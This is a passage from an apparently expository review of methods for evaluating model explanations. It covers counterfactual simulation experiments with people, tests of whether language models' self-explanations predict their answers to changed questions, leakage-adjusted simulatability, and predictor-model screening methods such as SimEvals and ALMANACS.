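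Counterfactual questions were the hardest by every measure. In the six experiments, correct answers took 9 to 21 seconds longer than on simulation questions, and participants rated the counterfactual questions 0.3 to 1 point harder on a five-point scale. Lage and colleagues estimate that someone who got 90% of the simulation questions right would get 62% to 86% of the counterfactual ones right, depending on the experiment. The difference in accuracy was clear in all but one experiment, even though guessing would get half of the yes-or-no counterfactual questions right.

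Lage and colleagues suggest that participants first worked out the original answer and then reasoned further. Participants have to go through the rules twice to answer a counterfactual question of this kind, because they need to know whether the recommendation fitted before the change as well as after it.

Each new concept in the rules slowed people down by about six seconds, more than any other feature of the rules. Each extra rule added about one second, and repeating conditions had no clear effect. People took longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was spelled out in the rules, by 8 seconds for recipes and 13 for medicines. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that the extra definitions made the list harder to scan.

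None of these features had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over complicated rules instead of making more mistakes. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that complexity made no difference.

The researchers wrote the rules behind these recommendations by hand instead of training a model. The experiments therefore measure how easily people can reason with a complete and true explanation, not how they cope with one that is only approximately right.

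Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through models trained on artificial data with no real-world meaning. Participants calculated the output for one input by following a decision tree or filling in sums on a worksheet. They then saw the same input with one number changed, along with any sums they had already done, and had to give the new output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 930 people who passed the checks.

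| Model | Original input | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64 | 62 |
| Small neural network | 60 | 54 |

For the neural network, participants' accuracy after the change was indistinguishable from guessing. In a weighted sum, changing one number affects only one term, so the result is easy to update. In the neural network, each number feeds into several intermediate sums, so a participant may have to redo most of the calculations on the page.

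With decision trees and weighted sums, questions about the edited input were about as easy as questions about the original. Slack and colleagues asked only for the new output, so participants didn't have to compare two answers, as they did with the alien recommendations. The wording of counterfactual questions therefore partly determines how much harder they are.

### Experiments in which people made the edits

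Arora and colleagues asked 173 crowd workers to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier's prediction would switch between genuine and fake. People judge such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, while the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so common sense was of little help.

For each review, participants guessed the classifier's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction, and preferably flip the prediction. They could see the confidence change as they typed. On 20 training reviews, some participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the words that supposedly mattered most. On the 10 test reviews, no one saw explanations, but everyone still saw the confidence. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember than if the whole test had come at the end.

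One of the classifiers was based on BERT, an early neural language model. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that participants flipped.

| Explanation | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Weights from a simpler imitation | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same weights plus a list of cue words | 40.6 | 31.6 |

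The last two explanations came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate the BERT classifier. The cue words were the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with genuine reviews and the 20 it associated most strongly with fake ones.

Integrated Gradients helped people while they could see it, but what they learned didn't carry over to the test reviews, where only the cue words produced a clear improvement. A participant who remembers the cue words can insert "genuine" ones into any review without understanding much else about the classifier. But the cue words also describe the classifier's general behavior, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients each explain one prediction at a time.

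People guessed the classifier's predictions correctly between 56% and 61% of the time in all five groups, and none of the explanations clearly improved their guesses. Arora and colleagues argue that editing is a more sensitive test because people may know a few words that push the prediction one way without knowing how all the words in a review combine.

Edits also show whether people used the explanation. With LIME, 67% of the first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected if participants had changed words at random. They still flipped no more predictions than people without explanations, so inattention to the highlighting doesn't explain why LIME failed to help.

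*Rules or Weights?* compares predictions and edits by the same people. The models were small neural networks that used six attributes to grade wines or to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The researchers called the two outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep participants from using their knowledge of wine or mushrooms. One group saw a decision tree and another saw a set of weights, both of which described the network's behaviour on all inputs. A third group saw a mixture of the two.

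The 340 participants predicted the network's output for 40 items and learned the right answer after each. They then edited 40 items, choosing one attribute each time and moving a slider, without being told whether the edit had worked. They saw the explanation for only some of the items.

In the prediction task, people who could see the decision tree were right 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wines. With the tree hidden, people were right 64% of the time for both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which suggests that weights are easier to remember than a tree. People predicted the mushroom network better with a visible tree than with visible weights (79% against 66%).

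For wines, 44% of edits worked in the group with weights and 27% in the group with the tree. For mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

The tree's poor result on wines may come from a flaw in the tree rather than from how people read it. People who used the tree made smaller changes, probably because it gave them exact thresholds to cross, but the network's thresholds could be different. The researchers had chosen items on which the explanation and the network agreed 90% of the time, but that didn't guarantee agreement on the edited versions.

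The paper concludes that counterfactual tasks are inherently harder than prediction. Its success rates are weak evidence for this, because guessing scores 50% in the prediction task, while an arbitrary edit may flip the output far less often. Participants also always made the edits second, without feedback. Better evidence comes from Lage and colleagues, who mixed the tasks, though their participants only judged ready-made edits. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, tested explanations of large errors in sales forecasts on 75 people, who answered 81% of the objective questions about the model correctly overall. According to Delaney and colleagues, participants did worse at introducing a change themselves than at predicting an outcome.

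### A model of how people choose their edits

*Rules or Weights?* also tried to explain how participants reached their answers. First, 24 students thought aloud during the tasks. When editing with the weights, some students worked out how far the total was from the boundary and divided by an attribute's weight, as in the loan example. Others had a rough sense of which attribute counted most and changed that one. Students with the tree moved an attribute past the threshold at the top or bottom of the tree. With either explanation, some students repeated an earlier edit.

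The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a program that imitates an individual participant. Its simulated memory makes a weight or threshold easier to recall the more often and the more recently the participant has used it. The program learns to favour strategies with a high value

V = U − γT,

where U is the probability that the strategy gives a correct answer (for an edit, that it flips the output), T is the time the strategy takes and γ is how much the participant minds spending time. The researchers tuned γ and a few other settings to each participant's answers.

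CoXAM reproduced the groups' average accuracy closely for predictions (a correlation of 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points) and less closely for edits (0.72 and 5.5 points). The researchers had tuned it on the same people's answers, so these figures don't show how well it would predict the results of a new study. On average, it gave the attribute that a participant chose a probability of 27% to 41%, depending on the group. Choosing at random among six attributes would give 17%, and assuming that people choose attributes in proportion to their importance to the network would give 24% to 35%.

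In the groups with the tree, the fitted program attributed about 43% of the edits to repeating an earlier edit, which was the fastest strategy and the least successful. The researchers inferred this share and did not observe it directly. If it is right, many wrong answers came from people saving effort and are weak evidence about the explanation.

### Costs and failure modes

Collecting edits takes more time than collecting predictions. The study of hotel reviews took 90 minutes per person and cost about $4,000 in total, including $20 per participant and small bonuses for correct guesses and successful edits. *Rules or Weights?* reports paying £7 for an average of 51 minutes, and the researchers turned away another 300 people who failed a comprehension test. Slack and colleagues paid $3.50 for a session they expected to last 20 to 30 minutes.

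Participants can make unrealistic edits even when they follow the instructions. In simulations with CoXAM, edits that went further past the explanation's threshold worked more often, so a participant who drags every slider to the end may score higher than one who calculates the right change. To account for this, the experimenter can limit the size of edits or report it alongside the success rate. Any limits also have to rule out impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married.

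Participants can use trial and error whenever they can see the model's response. Participants in the hotel study made an average of 7.5 edits per review, and those without explanations still flipped the model's prediction on between 12% and 15% of the test reviews. Hiding the response prevents trial and error but also keeps participants from correcting a mistaken idea. A compromise is to let them experiment during training, then test them without feedback and score only their first edit.

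Common sense is harder to exclude because what many models have learned agrees with it. Alien customers, neutral labels and artificial data all make common sense less useful, but they also make the task less realistic, as they do in forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* describes no control group without explanations, since all participants saw an explanation on some items, so we can't tell from its results whether the explanations improved anyone's edits.

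Leakage is a particular problem with counterfactual explanations. If the explanation for a rejected loan application is that one more unit of income would have secured the loan, a participant can copy that change. As in forward simulation, the experimenter can prevent this by explaining one applicant's refusal and asking for edits to another's application. Hase and Bansal found that some explanations improved people's answers about ready-made edits. They showed the explanation of the original input during the test, so to include counterfactual explanations, their design would have to explain one input and test people on another.

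## Testing language models' explanations of themselves with changed questions

Testing people on a different input from the one explained suits language models, because their self-explanations often contain general claims. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and the experimenter can check by asking the model.

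In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a test based on this idea. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions.
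3. A reader infers from the explanation how the target model will answer each related question, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The target model answers the related questions, and the experimenter counts how often the reader was right.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader trying to predict GPT-4's other answers.

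This is a loose form of counterfactual simulation because a question about pork belly differs from a question about a BLT in several ways, whereas an experimenter can change a single entry in a loan application and leave the rest alone. A wrong prediction shows that readers can't count on the stated reason to hold for other questions. It doesn't prove that the model gave a false reason for its first answer, since GPT-4 may have relied on the scarcity of pork for the BLT and on something else for the pork belly.

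Chen and colleagues score each explanation in two ways. Let C* be the set of related questions that the explanation settles, h(x′) the answer that the reader infers for question x′, and f(x′) the target model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of correct inferences:

precision = (number of x′ in C* for which h(x′) = f(x′)) / (number of x′ in C*).

Precision alone would reward a model for saying very little. An explanation that only restates the answer settles nothing except paraphrases of the original question, and the model will probably answer those consistently. The second score, simulation generality, therefore measures how varied the settled questions are:

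generality = 1 − (average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of questions in C*),

where α is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. In a poster about the work, Chen and colleagues compare two explanations. "Humans do not consume meat" settles questions about Christians, Americans and children, while "Muslims do not consume meat" settles only questions about Muslims.

For the BLT, suppose the first related question is whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, the second is whether a pepperoni pizza is difficult to find in Casablanca, and the third is whether cafés are easy to find there. From the explanation, a reader would infer "yes" to the first two but could not infer an answer to the third. If GPT-4 answers "no" about pork belly and "yes" about the pizza, precision is 1/2. One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words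 across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "to". The two questions the reader can answer share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight words, so their similarity is 0.25 and generality is 0.75. This measure treats "hard" and "difficult" as unrelated, so it somewhat overstates the variety. Chen and colleagues also used a measure that compares numerical representations of the questions' meaning.

### What a reader may infer

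Readers can disagree about what an explanation implies. In one example, a model was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, and it explained that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought this explanation implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

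To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked readers to judge entailment, meaning whether the answer to the new question follows from the explanation. Readers had to follow the explanation even if it was absurd. If a model explains that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can, the reader should predict that the model will answer that pigs can too. This prediction depends on the reader's own knowledge that pigs are omnivores, which the model might not share. Chen and colleagues accepted this risk because they thought checking the model's beliefs for every question would be too slow and difficult.

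The tests used two tasks. In StrategyQA, the model answered yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. In the other task, it picked the more helpful of two replies to an online post. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten related questions in the first task and six new pairs of replies in the second. The explanations implied an answer for about 59% of the related questions in StrategyQA and 79% of the new pairs.

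The readers were crowd workers who had passed an exam by answering at least 9 of 11 questions correctly. They still agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.50 for StrategyQA and 0.27 for the helpful replies on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, so Chen and colleagues used it as the reader for the second task. However, because people agreed so little, GPT-4 did not have to agree with them much to match that level.

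### Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The models wrote some explanations before answering, as step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), and others afterwards, as a justification. The table shows the percentage of correct inferences.

| Explanation | StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | StrategyQA, GPT-4 | Helpful replies, GPT-3.5 | Helpful replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 77.3 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
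| After the answer | 76.8 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise than reasoning written after it, because the answer then builds on the reasoning. They found that neither order was consistently better.

To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. A score below 50% makes sense because an argument for a wrong answer will often contradict the model's other answers. The test can therefore distinguish a defence of the wrong answer from a defence of the right one, but this is much easier than distinguishing two ordinary explanation methods whose scores differ by a few points.

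A perfect score is probably unattainable. When crowd workers explained their own answers and then answered related questions, their explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations of its answers to the same questions.

These scores have no baseline without explanations, so they don't show how much the explanations contributed. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. A reader who knew every true answer and ignored the explanations might therefore have predicted the models' answers correctly about 76% of the time, which is close to the average precision of 80%. The comparison is rough because the 76% refers to the original questions, not the related ones.

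Readers' knowledge of the right answer can't account for the scores on the helpful replies, where precision averaged 89% even though the models were right only 67% of the time. But the instructions for writing new pairs asked for examples where a reader could confidently guess the outcome. In some pairs, one reply may have been so clearly better that readers could predict the model's choice without an explanation.

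### Precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, based on their factual correctness and logic. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and order. The correlation between plausibility and precision across the four, averaged over all questions, was 0.012, or almost no relationship. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so people agreed somewhat about which explanations were plausible.

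This is direct evidence against using a forced choice to decide which of several similar self-explanations best predicts a model. Someone who picked the most plausible of the four would have gained almost no precision. The examples above show how plausibility and precision can differ. The claim about omnivores and chopsticks is absurd, but it would predict the model well if the model applied it consistently. The explanation about pork in Morocco is sensible, but it misled readers.

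The result is weaker evidence that plausibility and precision are unrelated in general. All four explanations came from two closely related models. If the explanations gave much the same reason, the differences in their precision were mostly due to chance, and no rating could have predicted them. An explanation in StrategyQA implied an answer to about six of its ten related questions, so one wrong inference changed its precision by about 17 points. The best and worst combinations in the table differ by only 7 points on that task. In the 2023 preprint of *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues wrote that noise in either measure could not explain the weak correlation. In the 2024 version, they make this claim only about noise in plausibility.

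The correlation also leaves out very bad explanations. The justifications of unchosen answers were far less precise than ordinary ones. People would probably have found many of them less plausible too, since they argued for wrong answers. Including them could well have produced a positive correlation.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations more precise. That is a reasonable worry, but they didn't train a model to test it.

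### Predicting part of a longer output

A reader can't predict the exact words a model will use when it writes a summary or gives advice. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an explanation narrows down what the output will contain. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony.

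They had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small units, such as "the key event" or "quotes", and write new inputs to which the explanation should apply. A new input counted only if every unit applied to it. Precision was then

(number of units that appear in the new output) / (number of units in the explanation).

For medical advice, the explanations contained details about the patient, such as persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing, and suggestions. The details determined whether an explanation applied to a new patient, and the suggestions determined its precision.

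Six students judged explanations by GPT-4 Turbo, a task that required no medical training. Precision for news summaries was 0.81 when the explanation came before the output and 0.89 when it came after. The corresponding figures for medical advice were only 0.51 and 0.59. In a larger evaluation of three models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. For news summaries, explaining first gave lower precision in the students' evaluation but higher precision for all three models in the larger one, so the order had no consistent effect.

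As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation while it answered the new inputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They concluded that the medical scores were low because the model departed from its explanations, not because the test was faulty. But GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes when splitting up 13 of the 30 medical explanations, compared with 1 of the 26 news explanations. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation gave it as a possible cause.

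New details can also change good advice. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up and train less hard. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. Under the test's rules, the original explanation still applies because the person still has chest pain during exercise. The changed advice therefore lowers precision, even though the explanation didn't rule out other factors.

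The high scores for news may also overstate the quality of the explanations. Almost any summary includes the key event, so a reader would expect it without an explanation, and the study had no baseline to measure this. The news explanations also scored higher on generality, at about 0.5 compared with 0.2 for medical advice. The prompt contributed to this difference, because it included an instruction to explain the summaries in abstract terms and a threat of a heavy penalty for details. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills better than they explain uses of knowledge, but two tasks with different prompts are weak evidence for this.

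### Predictions with and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, adds the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation. Readers first saw a StrategyQA question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicted the model's new answer. They then predicted it again after seeing the model's explanation.

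Hong and Roth also compared seven sets of changed questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, each wrote one set in the way that Chen and colleagues had used. The other four sets changed the original question in specific ways:

- Reversed assumption: after asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins, ask whether they could if someone gave them the size, shape and weight of pins.
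- Replaced term: change "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- Changed quantity: change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"
- Added context: change "Is this animal a good pet?" to "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"

In the study with people, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. The table shows how often they were right, with each percentage based on 100 predictions. It also shows how often a model's answer stayed the same after the question was changed, which is the score a person would get by always predicting the original answer. That column is based on the full set of questions, not just the ones the volunteers saw.

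| Changed question | Answer stayed the same (%) | People without explanation (%) | People with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 48 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 48 | 58 | 58 |
| Reversed assumption | 47 | 36 | 40 |
| Added context | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| Replaced term | 60 | 76 | 80 |
| Changed quantity | 60 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 54 | 61.4 | 63.4 |

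Explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 2 percentage points overall, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A gain that small could easily be due to chance. People's average confidence in their predictions still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

People did best on the types of question for which the models usually kept their original answer. Many participants may have assumed that a similar question would get the same answer. The study's instructions listed this as a typical way to reason when no explanation was available. People did worse than guessing on questions with a reversed assumption. Some wrote that the explanation didn't cover the new condition, so they couldn't tell how the model would respond.

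The participants' written reasons also show that people tended to predict correctly when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, such as the existence of programmes that provide free school lunches. They sometimes switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's answer.

Hong and Roth repeated the test with two language models as readers and found much larger gains. Explanations raised the weaker reader's score (GPT-3.5 Turbo) by about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger reader's (GPT-4.1) by about 15. GPT-4.1 predicted better without explanations, so it had less room to improve.

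Part of the difference between people and models comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, whereas the models could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong answer. The next table shows the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the questions GPT-4 wrote.

| Reader | Explanation | Made a prediction (%) | Right when it made one (%) | Right overall (%) |
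|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 57 | 84 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 91 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 77 | 86 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92 | 88 | 81 |

The explanations mainly made the reader models decline to predict less often. If the readers had tossed a coin whenever they declined, the gains would have been about half as large, at about 16 points instead of 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 7 instead of 15 for GPT-4.1.

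Model readers also tended to repeat the original answer. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1 did so 2 to 10 percentage points less often. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, the drop was 20 to 30 points on model-written questions and 1 to 15 points on the other types. Hong and Roth interpret this as a correction of a bias, but the drop alone doesn't show that predictions improved. The reader's task is to predict GPT-4, which may repeat its error, so repeating the original answer is a mistake only if GPT-4 answers the new question differently.

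### Which questions to ask

The choice of questions can decide whether an explanation seems useful. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised GPT-4.1's score by 23 points on questions with a changed quantity but by only 1 point on questions with added context. On the questions with added context, GPT-4.1 was already right 82% of the time without an explanation, so it had little room to improve.

Chen and colleagues' method favours questions that the explanation clearly answers. The model that writes the questions is given the explanation and tries to produce questions whose answers it can guess confidently. Readers then discard any questions that the explanation doesn't settle. The score therefore measures how the target model behaves where its explanation clearly applies, which may not be where its users need help. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that their results depend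 on the mix of questions, and suggested that users and developers choose the mix that matters to them.

Some questions test a model's factual knowledge instead of its stated reasoning. One example comes from the prompt that Chen and colleagues used to show models how to write related questions. In it, a model explains that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The sample answer is that the model will say yes because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram, but the explanation doesn't give the bill's weight.

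The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model compares weights exactly as it said, but estimates that a dollar bill weighs half a gram, it will answer no, and the reader's wrong prediction will count against the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise the question for this reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, arguing that it mainly tests whether the model's knowledge of the world matches the reader's.

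Another sample in the same prompt avoids the problem. In it, a model's explanation gives the length of a ballet as 45 minutes and of heart surgery as 3 to 6 hours. The related question is whether someone could watch the ballet twice before the surgery ends. The reader needs only these figures and arithmetic to work out the answer, so if the model's answer is no, it contradicts the explanation.

Chen and colleagues could reply that people who use a model fill gaps with their own knowledge, so a test of how well explanations work for people should let them do the same. That is a fair defence if the score is meant to measure how often the model will surprise users, but it works less well if the score is meant to compare explanations, because a model with unusual beliefs would lose points however well it described its reasoning. An experimenter could separate the effect of unusual beliefs from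 the quality of the explanation by also asking the model how much a dollar bill weighs, and scoring the prediction only if the model's answer agrees with the reader's assumption. This would require one more query for each missing fact, and queries now cost little money.

As in forward simulation, readers who know the right answers can predict a very accurate model's answers without its explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs its predictor model, in the prompt, not to assume that the target model will answer correctly, even when the question looks simple. This instruction keeps the predictor focused on the target model, but it can't make the question informative if the target model answers almost everything correctly.

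*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the target model a passage and a question about it, then changes only the question. If the passage contains the facts needed to answer, the reader has less need to guess what the model believes.

Mayne and colleagues take changed inputs from real data. Their target models answer questions about patients, employees and other people described by a fixed list of features, and each changed input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. This avoids nonsensical cases, such as patients with medically inconsistent features, and keeps the new case close enough for the explanation to be relevant. Changing two features at a time can also show whether an explanation captures how they interact. But this method needs a table of comparable cases, which doesn't exist for most questions people ask language models. Their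 main score, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in predicting the model's answers that explanations deliver.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, begin with real conversations and look for behaviour that needs explaining. In one conversation, the model Gemma 3 incorrectly described the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. An investigating model hypothesised that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

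Each such experiment provides a test question about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. Repeating each prompt 30 times matters because language models often give different answers to the same question, so a single answer might differ from the reader's prediction by chance. The edits that made little or no difference are hard to spot because the investigating model tried only edits that looked promising. A full investigation costs $1 to $2.

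Tests with narrower questions can give much more favourable results. Many studies plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model's explanation reveals that the hint affected its answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

Their own questions are selective too, because they removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a small rewording. This makes the correct answers more reliable but limits the test to behaviour with a clear cause that someone can find by editing the prompt.

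## Using a model in place of the human reader

Tests of language models' self-explanations quickly grow to include more questions than people can answer. When Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models, they used predictor models, which take the human's place, to make about 400,000 pairs of predictions, one with the explanation and one without. At half a minute per prediction, people would have needed about 6,800 hours. Predictor models also make a test easier to repeat, because researchers can run the same predictor with the same instructions a year later, whereas a new group of crowd workers will differ from the last one.

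How closely the predictor must resemble people depends on what the experiment is meant to show. An experimenter who wants to estimate how many outputs people would predict correctly needs a predictor that is about as accurate as people. An experimenter who wants to know which of two explanation methods would help people more can use a much more accurate predictor, as long as the method that helps it more would also help people more. If the experiment only tests whether an explanation contains information about the target model, the predictor doesn't need to resemble people.

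A model that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another. In the study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers about what explanations imply as often as the workers agreed with one another. But in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations helped both predictor models far more than they helped people, and helped the weaker model most.

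### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a predictor model to correct for leakage. Their target models answered common-sense questions and judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. The researchers trained the predictor, a 2019 language model called T5, on the target models' outputs. During training they randomly removed either the input or the explanation, so T5 learned to predict from each alone.

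This gives three predictions per item. If T5 can predict the output from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The gain on an item is 1 if only the prediction with the explanation is right, −1 if only the prediction without it is right, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on the other items).

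Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and the average gain is 20 points on those items and −5 points on the other 20 items. The raw gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is half as large, at (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5 points.

Hase and colleagues kept leaking items because a good explanation often points to the answer. As measured with T5, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time for the common-sense questions and 97% of the time for the sentence pairs. The drawback of weighting leaking and non-leaking items equally is that the remaining 3% of sentence pairs determine half the score. With one explanation method, T5 predicted 94% of the outputs for sentence pairs, but the method's adjusted score was −16 because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead T5.

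To check T5 against people, three of the researchers took its place on 600 items. They agreed with T5 on 78% of the items about whether the explanation leaked, but much less about whether it helped. The explanation helped T5 on 159 items and helped the researchers on 50 of those. It misled T5 on 85 items and misled the researchers on 23 of those. The rank correlation between the explanation's effect on T5 and its effect on the researchers was 0.29.

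The score for a single explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it would help a person. Averages over thousands of items could still rank methods as people would, but the researchers pooled the methods in this check, so it doesn't test whether the rankings match.

Researchers still use trained predictors of this kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one with the same architecture as the target model and uses its gain to approximate how useful explanations are to people. It cites an established correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness. However, Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from crowd workers and found no clear relationship between leakage-adjusted scores and how good people thought an explanation was, while leakage itself predicted the ratings best.

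### SimEvals: screening explanations before a user study

Experimenters can also use predictor models more modestly, to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) calls its version of this SimEvals. Experimenters collect examples of what participants would see, such as a person's record and LIME weights, along with the right answer to the question they would face. They then train a small model, the agent, on some of these examples and test it on others. If the agent can't learn to answer from an explanation, people probably can't either.

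The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks involving classifiers of tabular data. The first was forward simulation, for which they used Hase and Bansal's published results. The second was judging whether raising a given feature would raise the model's output. The third was judging whether the model had learned from faulty data, in which the ages of some high earners had been replaced with the average age. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 questions with feedback and then 15 without.

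The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read it directly. A dash means the researchers reported no such comparison in their main results.

| Explanation | Model's output, agent | Model's output, people | Effect of a change, agent | Effect of a change, people | Faulty data, agent | Faulty data, people |
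|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94 | 82 | 95 | 69 | 76 | 48 |
| Anchor | 89 | 76 | – | – | – | – |
| SHAP | – | – | 53 | 41 | 100 | 67 |
| GAM | – | – | 54 | 46 | 100 | 64 |
| None | 82 | 71 | 56 | 49 | 67 | 41 |

When explanations clearly differed in how much they helped the agents, they also differed in how much they helped people. SHAP was useless for predicting the effect of a change, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues would suggest, but it was among the best at revealing the faulty data. An experimenter who screened explanations on one question would therefore have picked the wrong method for another.

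The agents' accuracy did not predict how well people would do. With LIME, the agent was almost always right about the effect of a change, while people averaged 69% and varied widely, probably because only some of them worked out how to use the weights. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to forecast people's, and recommend paying attention only to large differences.

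On forward simulation, the methods ranked in the same order for the agent as for Hase and Bansal's participants, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two were doing different tasks. The agent received each test record with the LIME weights for that record, which nearly add up to the classifier's output. It could therefore learn to add the weights and ignore everything else, which would explain why it reached 100% accuracy after seeing 100 examples. The participants saw explanations only of other records.

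*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compares SimEvals with an earlier user study of fraud detection. Both found no difference between three explanation methods. This agreement is encouraging, but the samples were small, so both could easily have missed a real difference.

### ALMANACS: a benchmark with a language model as the predictor

Large language models can act as predictors without being trained for the task, because they can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 this way in a standard test for explanations of language models. The test's yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics, including hiring, moral dilemmas, harmful requests and power seeking. None has an objectively right answer, so GPT-4 can't predict the target model's answer just by knowing the truth.

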